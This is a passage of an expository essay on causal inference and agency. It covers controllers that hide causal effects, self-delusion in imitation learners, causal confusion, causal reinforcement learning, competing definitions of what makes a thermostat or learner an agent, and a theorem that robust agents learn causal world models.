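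The difficulty then lies in the independence test, which Boeken and Mooij take as given. *Signature Kernel Conditional Independence Tests in Causal Discovery for Stochastic Processes* (2024) gives an example with a cycle in which its own kind of test can't recover the full graph. *An Asymmetric Independence Model for Causal Discovery on Path Spaces* (2025) reports a small demonstration in which a modified algorithm used data on cyclic systems to estimate the set of graphs that imply the same independences. That set can still contain several graphs. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that some feedback structures imply exactly the same independences, so no independence test can distinguish them.

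*Discovering Mechanistic Causality from Time Series* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses control theory to search for causes without relying on correlations. It treats the search as a set of imaginary control problems and solves them using recorded trajectories. For linear systems whose dynamics don't change, the paper gives conditions under which this test can distinguish independence, full causation, partial causation and a hidden common cause.

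Researchers often have only data taken after a system has settled. In *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, Blom and Mooij (2021) study systems in which a variable responds to a lasting change at first but then returns to its original value. The room with an integral controller is an example. At rest, the controller's rule becomes $0 = k(R - P)$, so the reference alone determines the temperature. The heater's output must then satisfy $O = P - D$, so it depends on the temperature and the weather. A graph built from these equations has an arrow from the temperature to the heater and none in the other direction. But disconnecting the controller and forcing the heater on would warm the room.

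Blom and Mooij show that discovery algorithms can return misleading arrows from data of this kind. They suggest this may be one reason such algorithms disagree with biologists' accepted diagrams of how proteins in a cell affect each other.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that these failures are widespread and differ from cancelling paths, but argues that they do no harm if researchers use each model only at its own time scale. On this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat doesn't cause the room's long-run temperature, so a long-run model with no arrow from the oven to the temperature is correct. That seems right for anyone who plans to leave the thermostat connected. But an agent that wants to replace the thermostat needs the short-run model, which it can't learn from data collected only at the long time scale.

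Experiments can reveal causal effects that a working controller hides. If a researcher disconnects the controller and sets the heater by hand, the temperature follows the heater, and the correlation between them appears at once. If the researcher leaves the controller connected and opens a window, the temperature hardly changes. Kennaway treats this missing effect as a clue that something is controlling the temperature. Powers's followers use the same test.

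Setting the controlled variable itself is harder. The controller cancels a gentle push as it would any other disturbance, and a push strong enough to overcome the controller drives it into an abnormal state. If someone holds the room one degree above its reference temperature, for example, an integral controller keeps reducing its output until the heater is off. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, adds that feedback does not hold a variable constant, although people often describe it that way. A controller needs deviations to respond to, and an intervention that fixes the variable removes them.

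Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, prove that experiments can recover a causal graph even when effects cancel. Suppose that gene A directly raises the activity of gene C by one unit, but also raises gene B, which lowers C by one unit. Raising A then leaves C unchanged, but raising A while holding B fixed raises C by one unit. The method always has a starting point, because any variable that has effects must affect at least one other variable by a single route, and no second route exists to cancel that effect. The number of experiments grows with the square of the number of variables, and some experiments must fix several variables at once.

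The proof assumes there are no cycles or hidden common causes, so it doesn't cover a thermostat, but the same kind of experiment still works on one. With the heater's output held fixed, opening a window makes the room cold.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

An agent that imitates an expert can mislead itself in a different way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner watches many of these games without being told what the expert knows, and forms an accurate probabilistic model of them.

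Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the opened box. Each value of $\theta$ has probability ½, and $P(a \mid \theta)$ is 1 if $a = \theta$ and 0 otherwise. As long as the learner only watches the expert, its predictions are always correct. When the expert opens box 1, for example, the learner predicts a prize.

Then the learner has to play. Its model gives each box an even chance of being opened, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it calculates

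$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The agent is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The mistake is in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which describes how the expert's knowledge determines the expert's choice. The learner picked at random without knowing $\theta$, so its choice is no evidence about $\theta$. Treating the choice as an intervention deletes the factor, just as forcing up a thermometer's reading deletes the link from the temperature:

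$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

The learner now gives itself a 50% chance of the prize, which is correct. Once it has seen the outcome $o$, it can update on that:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

So an agent can't learn about the world from having chosen an action, only from what the action leads to.

To apply this rule, the learner needs to know the causal order. Suppose a game-show host puts the prize in whichever box the player picks. The recorded games would look the same, but picking any box would now guarantee the prize. No amount of data on boxes and prizes would show the learner which of the two games it was in.

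The remedy also determines how the learner should act. It should open each box with the expert's probability of opening it, averaged over its own current beliefs about $\theta$. Equivalently, it can draw a value of $\theta$ at random from those beliefs and do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, which Ortega and colleagues derive here by treating actions as interventions. Control engineers and designers of reinforcement learning algorithms usually avoid the delusion without thinking about it, because actions in their models are inputs rather than something to be explained.

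A longer game shows how the delusion grows. In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown chances of reward. Ortega and colleagues use five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A learner that imitates this expert starts out thinking all five equally likely to be the best. Suppose that it tries arm 3 and gets nothing:

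| How the learner treats its own choice | Evidence from the choice | Evidence from the failure | New probability that arm 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the expert's choice | 6 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 against | 33% |
| As an intervention | None | 3 to 1 against | 8% |

The deluded learner becomes more confident in arm 3 even though the arm failed to pay, because it gives its own choice more weight than the failure. Every further try has the same effect, so the learner tends to get stuck on whichever arm it happened to try early on. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With the mistaken update, two of the three learners settled on a wrong arm, and one of them chose it in 19 of the 20 rounds. With the correct update, all three were mostly choosing the best arm by the end. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the odds in the table explain the results.

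The problem disappears if the learner can see what the expert knows. If $\theta$ is visible, the choice adds no information about it, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Rich observations can have nearly the same effect. For example, a camera image of a kitchen may clearly show which task the expert is doing. The delusion is worst when the observations reveal little about $\theta$ and the agent can't investigate.

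An agent can make the same mistake when it conditions on a goal. Some systems learn from recorded behaviour by labelling each record with the result achieved, and later choose actions by conditioning the model on a good result. But choosing a goal is also an action, and it is not evidence that the goal is easy to reach. Treating it as evidence is closely related to the error of the gambler who assumes he will win and infers that he is lucky.

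### Language models and their own words

Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which an AI claims that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the AI agrees, but it goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. In text written by people, a confident statement about a menu is good evidence about the menu, because the writer has probably read it. A model trained to predict such text may therefore treat its own guess as something a knowledgeable person wrote. If developers add the model's text to the training data for its successor, the mistakes in that text will look even better supported.

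Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The learner acts, and its own action determines what happens next. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what the right action would have been, and the training penalises the learner for having given that action a low probability. The training doesn't reward the learner for trusting its earlier guesses, because the expert's answers don't depend on them.

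This needs an expert who is available during training, because recordings of the expert are not enough in general. If the expert opened box 1 in a recorded game and the learner opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what to do next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that game. Adding more recordings doesn't solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem and say a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden factors might be.

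Their argument concerns models that learn by predicting text. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on the models' own output, and by the same argument this should help. If a model's reward depends on what is really on the menu, relying on its own earlier guess will reduce its reward, so training should discourage the habit. But this would work only for hidden facts that affect the reward. A reward based on whether the conversation sounds convincing would not correct the delusion.

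### Copying the wrong cause

A learner can also misread an expert's behaviour when nothing important is hidden. Suppose a system learns to drive from recordings that show the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of what is on the road. But a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts very well whether the driver will brake.

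In a made-up example, the driver brakes a tenth of the time, in spells that last ten readings on average. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light was on at the last reading is wrong only at the start and end of each spell, so it agrees with the driver 98% of the time. A policy that watches for pedestrians might agree only 95% of the time, and would look worse. But in a real car, the first policy never brakes, because the light doesn't come on until someone has braked.

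De Haan and colleagues described this problem in 2019 as *causal confusion*. The light is an effect of braking, but the learner mistakes it for a cause. Giving an imitator more information can make it worse, because it would have to look at the road if the light were covered. More recordings from the same driver don't help, because the light predicts braking equally well in all of them. A short test drive would expose the mistake, and so would asking the driver what to do when the light is off and a pedestrian is crossing.

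An imitator may also lack information that the expert had. Bareinboim and colleagues give a test that uses the causal graph, and which variables each of them observes, to determine whether the imitator can match the expert's performance by copying the expert's recorded actions. The imitator doesn't need to know how that performance is measured.

### When an inclination is evidence

In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl studied bandit problems in which an unobserved factor affects both what the agent is inclined to do and how well each option works. For example, something about a football penalty taker's stance that she isn't aware of might make her feel like shooting to one side, and the goalkeeper might have learned to read it.

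| How she chooses a side | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 70% |
| Go against her inclination | 90% |

These chances are the same whether she shoots left or right. In records of her past penalties, both sides therefore succeed half the time. When an ordinary bandit algorithm tries the sides at random, both succeed 70% of the time. Either way, the side she picks seems not to matter. The only sign of a confounder is the difference between 50% and 70%, because without a confounder, following her inclination and tossing a coin would work equally well.

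To reach 90%, the penalty taker has to notice which side she feels like choosing before she shoots, and treat that inclination as an observation. Her inclination is evidence about where the goalkeeper will dive because it depends on her stance, which also affects the goalkeeper. The learner's choice between the two boxes was no evidence because it was made by a random draw unrelated to the prize. Once the penalty taker has noted her inclination, the shot itself is still an intervention.

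Bareinboim and colleagues call such a policy *counterfactual*, because the agent asks what would happen if it did something other than what it was about to do. They place this question on the third level of a hierarchy, above seeing (passive observation) and doing (the effects of actions). Ordinary reinforcement learning experiments belong to the second level. The method works only if the agent can register its inclination before acting on it, and still has an inclination once it knows it may overrule it. The method would also stop working if the goalkeeper realized what the agent was doing.

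### Combining records with experiments

An agent that has old records and can also experiment shouldn't simply pool the records with its experimental results, because the records may be confounded, but it shouldn't discard them either. Bareinboim and colleagues call methods that handle this systematically *causal reinforcement learning*. They describe the environment as a set of causal mechanisms, some with unobserved inputs, and give the agent a causal graph that omits the details of the mechanisms but shows where unobserved common causes may be present. The agent uses the graph to work out which effects it can calculate from the records and which it has to test.

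If the records include every confounder $z$, the effect of an action $a$ on a reward $r$ is easy to calculate. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, give the standard formula:

$$P(r \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(r \mid a, z)\,P(z)$$

To adjust for a confounder, the agent averages the action's results across the groups the confounder defines, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In the clinic described earlier, physicians gave treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients, none of whom recovered, and treatment B to everyone else, 37.5% of whom did. Age is the confounder, but the adjustment fails even if the clinic recorded every patient's age, because it requires the recovery rate of younger patients on treatment A, and no younger patient received it.

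The records still limit the possible answers. Of all the clinic's patients, 30% received B and recovered, and 50% received B and did not. The other 20% received A, and nobody knows how they would have done on B. So if everyone had received B, between 30% and 50% would have recovered. For A, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 80%. The true figures in the example are 30% for B and 40% for A, both within these ranges.

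These ranges are useful at the start of an experiment. If eight of the first ten patients assigned to B at random recover, the agent knows that they were lucky, because the true rate can't be above 50%. If the upper limit for A had been below 30%, the agent could have dropped A without trying it on anyone. An agent that took the recovery rates in the records as the true rates would start out convinced that A cures nobody, and might need many trials to correct this. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the agent first learns what it safely can from records and then refines its policy through experiments. They extend it from single choices to treatments given in several stages.

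Causal reinforcement learning also covers whether an agent should intervene at all, and on which variables. An agent that sets a heater to a constant output may do worse than one that leaves the thermostat connected, because fixing the output removes the feedback that compensated for changes in the weather. An agent that always sets every variable it can would never discover this.

All of these methods depend on assumptions that an agent can't fully test from the records. The ranges for the clinic hold only if new patients resemble the old ones and each treatment works equally well whether a physician or an experimenter chose it. Narrower answers usually require a causal graph, and each arrow missing from the graph assumes that one variable doesn't directly affect another. Ge and colleagues point out that most existing work on causal decision-making assumes either detailed prior knowledge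 or a strong causal model. An agent could try to learn the graph from the records instead. But if those records come from a system that someone was already controlling well, they may show the pattern Kennaway found, in which the strongest correlations are between variables that don't directly affect each other.

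## What separates a thermostat from an agent?

The Q-learner in the room with the burner learns the thermostat's policy of heating the room only when it is cold. In identical rooms, an observer could not tell the two machines apart, yet many people would call the learner an agent and hesitate to call the thermostat one. Any difference must lie in how each machine got its rule, what happens inside it, or what it would do if something changed.

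### Feedback and the problem of finding the goal

By the 1943 definition, both machines are teleological because each one's next action depends on how far the room is from being warm. The definition is based only on what an observer can see, and it applies equally to machines, animals and people.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to almost all of the 1943 paper, which defines "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. His more serious objection was that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat warms the room, but it also burns gas and wears out its switch, and we probably call the warm room its goal because that is why we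 bought it. The goals of most reinforcement learners also depend on human purposes, since a designer typically specifies both the reward and the description of the state in advance (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025, *Goals and the Structure of Experience*).

Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback as an object's effects acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This leaves out the goal, and a hot stone cooling in a room seems to satisfy it, though nobody thinks the stone is trying to reach room temperature. As the stone loses heat, the gap between its temperature and the room's narrows, which slows the loss. The gap also obeys $de/dt = -ke$, the equation for the error of an integral controller.

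A defender of the feedback answer can reply that the thermostat and the stone behave differently when someone opens a window. An integral controller brings the room back to its reference temperature despite a steady draught, while the stone cools to the new temperature of its surroundings. Powers's followers can therefore use their disturbance test to distinguish the two without appealing to what an owner wants, though the test can't show that the goal belongs to the machine in some deeper sense.

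In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's comments on their earlier paper. They complained that he had given no account of purpose himself, and thought this weakened his criticism. In a rejoinder in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*, Taylor denied that the omission weakened his criticism, but supplied an account anyway. He argued that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief can be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses had believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

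### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

If beliefs can be tacit, we need some way to tell whether a machine has them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we assume it does and see how well that predicts its behavior. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system from its construction and the laws of physics. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act on that. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behavior well.

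Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, neither description is clearly better, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much easier to describe by its goal. For example, AlphaGo's policy network chooses good moves in the board game Go even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

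Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let $M_d(y)$ be the probability that a *device*, a system defined by its reactions to inputs, would produce the behaviour $y$, averaged over many possible devices. Let $M_g(y)$ be the same average over agents with different goals. If both kinds of system are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}$$

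They tested the formula on an object moving through a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The candidate agents each headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The likelihoods that they report imply these odds:

| What the object did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
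| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds are about a trillion to one that it was a device if agents can't change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent if they occasionally can. Both calculations use the same movements, so the result depends heavily on which agents the observer considers possible.

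The same formulas show that a thermostat is so close to the boundary between device and agent that the number of candidate goals can decide how we classify it. Suppose we watch the room with the burner for 30 hours, 10 of them cold, and the burner is on exactly when the room is cold. Under the device description, we must learn the burner's behavior separately for cold hours and other hours, which gives this record a probability of $1/(11 \times 21)$, or 1 in 231. If only one of $N$ equally likely goals fits the record, its probability under the agent description is about $1/(31N)$. The odds are therefore 1.9 to 1 for an agent with four candidate goals, but 1.3 to 1 for a device with ten.

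The calculation gives the same result for the Q-learner, because it uses only the record of what the machine did. We can tell the two machines apart only by changing something and watching what happens.

### Spoiling the food

Psychologists face a similar problem when a rat presses a lever for food. The rat may expect the food and want it, or it may press only out of a habit that food strengthened in the past. Blaisdell (2008) explains in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* that an action is usually considered goal-directed if it depends on both the value of its outcome and the link between the action and that outcome.

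*Devaluation* tests whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and to pull a chain. For each rat, one action earned sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. They then made the rats averse to one of these foods by pairing it with a mild toxin. When the rats could choose between the lever and the chain again, they reduced only the action that had earned the devalued food. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions, and a habit shouldn't have changed so quickly, since nothing bad had ever followed the action itself. So the rats seem to have learned which action led to which food. However, Blaisdell notes that in most cases an animal has to taste the devalued food again during the test before it responds less.

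*Contingency* tests change what the action brings about. In a 1979 experiment by Peter Holland, a tone signalled food, but the food didn't come if the animal approached the feeder during the tone. The animals came to approach the feeder anyway. The approach looked goal-directed, but losing food didn't stop it, and Blaisdell classes it as a reflex-like response to the tone.

We can run both tests on the machines. To devalue warmth for the Q-learner, we put it in warm rooms that no longer earn a reward, with no burner to operate, and then return it to a cold room. Its table still gives 4.15 for lighting the burner and 3.74 for leaving it off, because an entry changes only when the learner takes that action. It therefore lights the burner, as an animal acting from habit would. A learner that plans with a model would combine the new reward with its model of the burner's effects and leave the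 burner off.

The thermostat passes the devaluation test, surprisingly, if turning down the dial counts as devaluing warmth, because it responds at once. But it fails the contingency test. If we replace the burner with an air conditioner, the thermostat in a cold room keeps it on forever. If the Q-learner is still learning, moves each estimate a tenth of the way to its new target, and always takes the action with the higher estimate, it runs the air conditioner for five cold hours before leaving it off for the first time. It then tries the air conditioner again from time to time, but less and less often.

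Each machine passes one test that the other fails or passes only slowly. The animal criterion requires passing both, so it excludes the thermostat and casts doubt on a learner that many people would readily call an agent. By this standard, the important difference is whether a machine stores the link between action and outcome separately from the outcome's value.

### Changing what the action does

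In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues use something like the contingency test as their whole definition of an agent. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to prices and it knew about the change. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They argue that a method like Orseau and colleagues' could mistake this rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

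The definition uses two kinds of diagram. A *causal influence diagram* is a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions, some as utilities (what the agent is trying to increase) and the rest as chance. To draw one, we normally need to know in advance who is deciding what. A *mechanised causal graph* avoids this by giving every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. We can then experiment on the mechanisms to find out which variables are decisions.

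Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The graph is $D \to X \to U$, for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

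$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The discovery procedure changes one mechanism at a time and lets the mouse learn about each change over repeated trials.

1. Make the ice worse, so that the mouse usually slips. Choosing left now gives 0.70, and the mouse switches to left. Draw an arrow from the mechanism of $X$ to the mechanism of $D$.
2. Restore the ice and move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. The mouse switches again, which gives an arrow from the mechanism of $U$ to the mechanism of $D$.
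3. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then change the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, then move the cheese. The mouse again does not adapt, so its earlier response depended on being able to affect the outcome.

The mouse's response to the cheese passes both checks because it doesn't depend on anything further downstream and it disappears when the choice has no effect. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that represents such a response *terminal*. The variable at the start of a terminal arrow is a utility and the one at its end is a decision, so the procedure identifies the mouse as an agent that wants cheese. They prove that the procedure always finds the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible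 choice after every change and has a fixed way of breaking ties.

If we run the procedure on a thermostat and make its heater cool the room, the thermostat's rule stays the same. No arrow leads into its mechanism, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

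This explains why it seems natural to say that a thermostat has a purpose and also that it doesn't care about anything. However, whether a system counts as an agent depends on how long we give it to adapt. The Q-learner doesn't adapt within an hour of the burner being replaced, but it does within a hundred hours. Over a month, the thermostat's behaviour may change too, because an engineer may rewire it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also points out that the procedure finds an agent if the modeller includes the mechanism nodes and none if the modeller leaves them out, even when the two graphs describe essentially the same causal model. It proposes instead a continuous measure of how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour, which is closer to Dennett's original idea.

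### Choosing once or choosing among many

Some researchers instead look for a process inside the machine that compares options. In *Selection vs Control*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Abram Demski argues that "optimisation" covers two different things. *Selection* tries many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best, so only the final choice matters. *Control* gets a single attempt, so every step matters, as with a heat-seeking missile that can't try several routes before choosing one.

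A thermostat controls but does not select. A Q-learner can do either, depending on how its owner uses it. If it trains in a simulator and the owner installs only the finished policy, its training is a selection process that produces a controller. If it learns in a real house, it is controlling from the start, because its mistakes change the temperature for the people living there. Demski observes that researchers first developed reinforcement learning for control problems but now often use its algorithms for selection.

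The two can also be nested. A chess program plays a real game one move at a time, but it chooses each move by searching through many simulated ones. An earlier essay on learned optimisers counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally like this. That definition excludes thermostats and bottle caps, but it would also exclude a missile that tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by a formula. Demski thinks that machines become agent-like at some point before they search.

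He seems right. The linear quadratic regulator multiplies the error by 0.618, while a planner with the same model and costs could test thousands of sequences and arrive at almost the same action. Calling only the planner an agent would make agency depend on whether somebody had already solved the equation. Search matters more when no formula exists, because the planner can handle situations that nobody worked out beforehand. Demski admits that he can't define his distinction precisely, and suspects that it may separate two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

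### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent can only be decided relative to certain choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in light of that goal, and they argue that each of these four conditions depends on a choice.

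- **Boundary.** A reinforcement learner might consist of its whole neural network and random number generator, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the best policy can differ between the two.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues themselves accept.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output "wants" to give that output, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with everything any system does.
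- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy does different things in different states, which could count as adapting. It also always does the same thing in the same state, which could count as not adapting.

The choice of variables can even change the number of agents found in a system. In the actor-critic method, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. In a detailed graph of this system, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, a critic that aims for accurate estimates and an actor that aims for actions the critic rates highly. In a coarser graph, they find a single agent that aims for reward.

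Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples are convincing as far as they go, but they claim too much when they call the choices "arbitrary". Speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. Similarly, once we specify the thermostat's boundary, the change to its heater and the time allowed, whether it adapts is a matter of fact. Experiments also narrow down the possible goals more than observation alone does. A goal of zero reward fits everything the mouse did, but it doesn't predict that the mouse will switch sides when the cheese moves.

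### Machines on which the answers disagree

AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent under the intentional stance, because we can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win. The trained network alone doesn't count as one under the causal definition, because if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, it would keep playing for more territory until somebody retrained it. The network also does no searching by itself, although the full program searches through possible games before each move.

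Ashby's homeostat is nearly the opposite case. It has no stored knowledge of what its outputs do, and describing its goal is hardly simpler than describing its switches. Yet when Ashby reversed one of its connections, the homeostat changed its settings until it was stable again. Under the informal version of the causal definition, this makes it a better candidate for agency than a world-class Go network. Nussbaum's controller, which determines on its own whether its output raises or lowers a variable, qualifies for the same reason.

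These verdicts conflict mainly because the definitions help with different predictions. Someone about to play AlphaGo under the normal rules should assume it wants to win. But anyone planning to move a machine into a new environment needs to know whether it will notice that its actions have different effects there, and the intentional stance may get this badly wrong.

Whether a machine has stopped learning doesn't settle whether it is an agent either. A policy trained on both rooms with heaters and rooms with air conditioners can start with a small push and use the result to choose which direction to push next. Its parameters don't change after training, so it looks like the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues exclude. But if we swap the heater for an air conditioner before starting the policy, its later actions will reverse and the room will still reach its target temperature. Whether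 that counts as a new policy or the same policy responding to new observations depends on the frame.

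## Must a capable general agent have learned a causal model?

An integral controller can hold a room at 20°C without a model of the house, and Brooks thought robots could do much more without one. The good regulator theorem doesn't show that a capable agent needs a causal model, since even a constant action qualifies as a model under it. Two newer theorems, both from researchers at Google DeepMind, assume only that an agent does well in many different situations, and show that an observer could then work out from the agent's choices how its environment behaves. The situations differ in their environment in one theorem and in the agent's goal in the other, and an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments.

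### New environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment was but has to make good decisions without first experimenting on them.

In a version with invented numbers, half of a hospital's patients have disease X, half have disease Y, and 80% have both or neither. The doctor can't test for the diseases and has to decide whether to give a whole ward a painkiller. The drug is worth 2 to a patient with Y and, because of its side effects, −1 to a patient without Y. In an ordinary ward its average value is 0.5, so the doctor should give it.

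The doctor moves to a ward where another team cured everyone of X some time ago. If X causes Y, only 20% of these patients have Y, and the drug's average value is −0.4. If Y causes X, curing X did not affect Y, so half of them still have Y and the drug is still worth giving. The hospital's old records fit both possibilities equally well. A doctor who reliably decides correctly in both kinds of ward must know something that isn't in those records.

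A single decision reveals only whether the drug's value in that ward is positive. To get an exact figure, the proof mixes the ward with patients whose condition is known. Suppose that a share $q$ of the patients come from the ward cured of X and that all the others have Y. The doctor knows the shares but not which patient is which. If X causes Y, the drug's average value is

$$-0.4\,q + 2\,(1-q)$$

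which is positive until $q$ reaches 5/6. A doctor who always decides correctly will therefore stop giving the drug when the share passes 83%.

An observer who knows what the drug is worth, but not how the diseases are related, can reverse this calculation. If the doctor switches at $q = 5/6$, the drug's value in the cured ward must be $-2(1-q)/q = -0.4$, so 20% of those patients have Y. The same calculation for patients who all have X gives 80%. Since setting X changes the probability of Y, X must be a cause of Y.

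With more variables, the method starts from those that directly affect the utility and works backwards. For each variable, it fixes the others in different combinations, and those that change the variable's probability are its direct causes. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments an agent's optimal decisions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect the utility, including every probability in it. For example, the observer can learn how hidden diseases cause each other by watching only when a doctor prescribes a painkiller.

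The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the doctor may lose up to 0.1 per patient compared with the best decision, the switch can come anywhere between 79% and 87.5%, and the observer can place the probability of Y between 0.16 and 0.24. In general, when the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The observer may miss weak causal links but won't add false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low after any such change. The same model would serve for other goals, since the graph doesn't depend on what the drug is worth.

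If the training data can't distinguish $X \to Y$ from $Y \to X$, no learning algorithm can guarantee good decisions after every change to X and Y, however much of the same kind of data it gets. Learning to cope with new environments therefore includes a causal discovery problem, even when causal discovery isn't an explicit goal.

### The assumptions about environments

The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes. These include fixing any variable at a value, shifting it by a constant or swapping its values around, even if the agent can't see that variable, and choosing among such changes at random. An agent that copes with fewer changes might need only part of the causal graph. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that has to find out for itself needs at least as much knowledge.

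Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision can affect its utility directly, but not by changing other variables that determine the utility. Diagnosis and forecasting usually meet this condition. Most problems in control and reinforcement learning don't. A thermostat, for example, switches on a heater to change the temperature. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to these problems, because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

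The best decision must depend on the environment. If the painkiller were free and had no side effects, a doctor could give it to everyone without knowing anything about the diseases.

The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. Suppose that opening a window makes a room's temperature more variable but leaves the average unchanged, and that the agent's utility depends only on the average. Its decisions then carry no information about the window's effect. Such cases require an exact coincidence, so an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Feedback loops can produce such coincidences systematically, but this should be less of a problem here because the agent also has to cope when someone fixes a controller's output, which exposes the effects the controller was hiding. However, the theorem only covers causal graphs without cycles.

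Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that makes the better of two decisions unless the worse one is within its permitted regret, in which case it chooses at random. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in value between the decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the simulated agents' decisions came from the true model of each environment, the test shows that an observer can recover a causal graph from an imperfect agent, but it doesn't show that trained agents acquire one.

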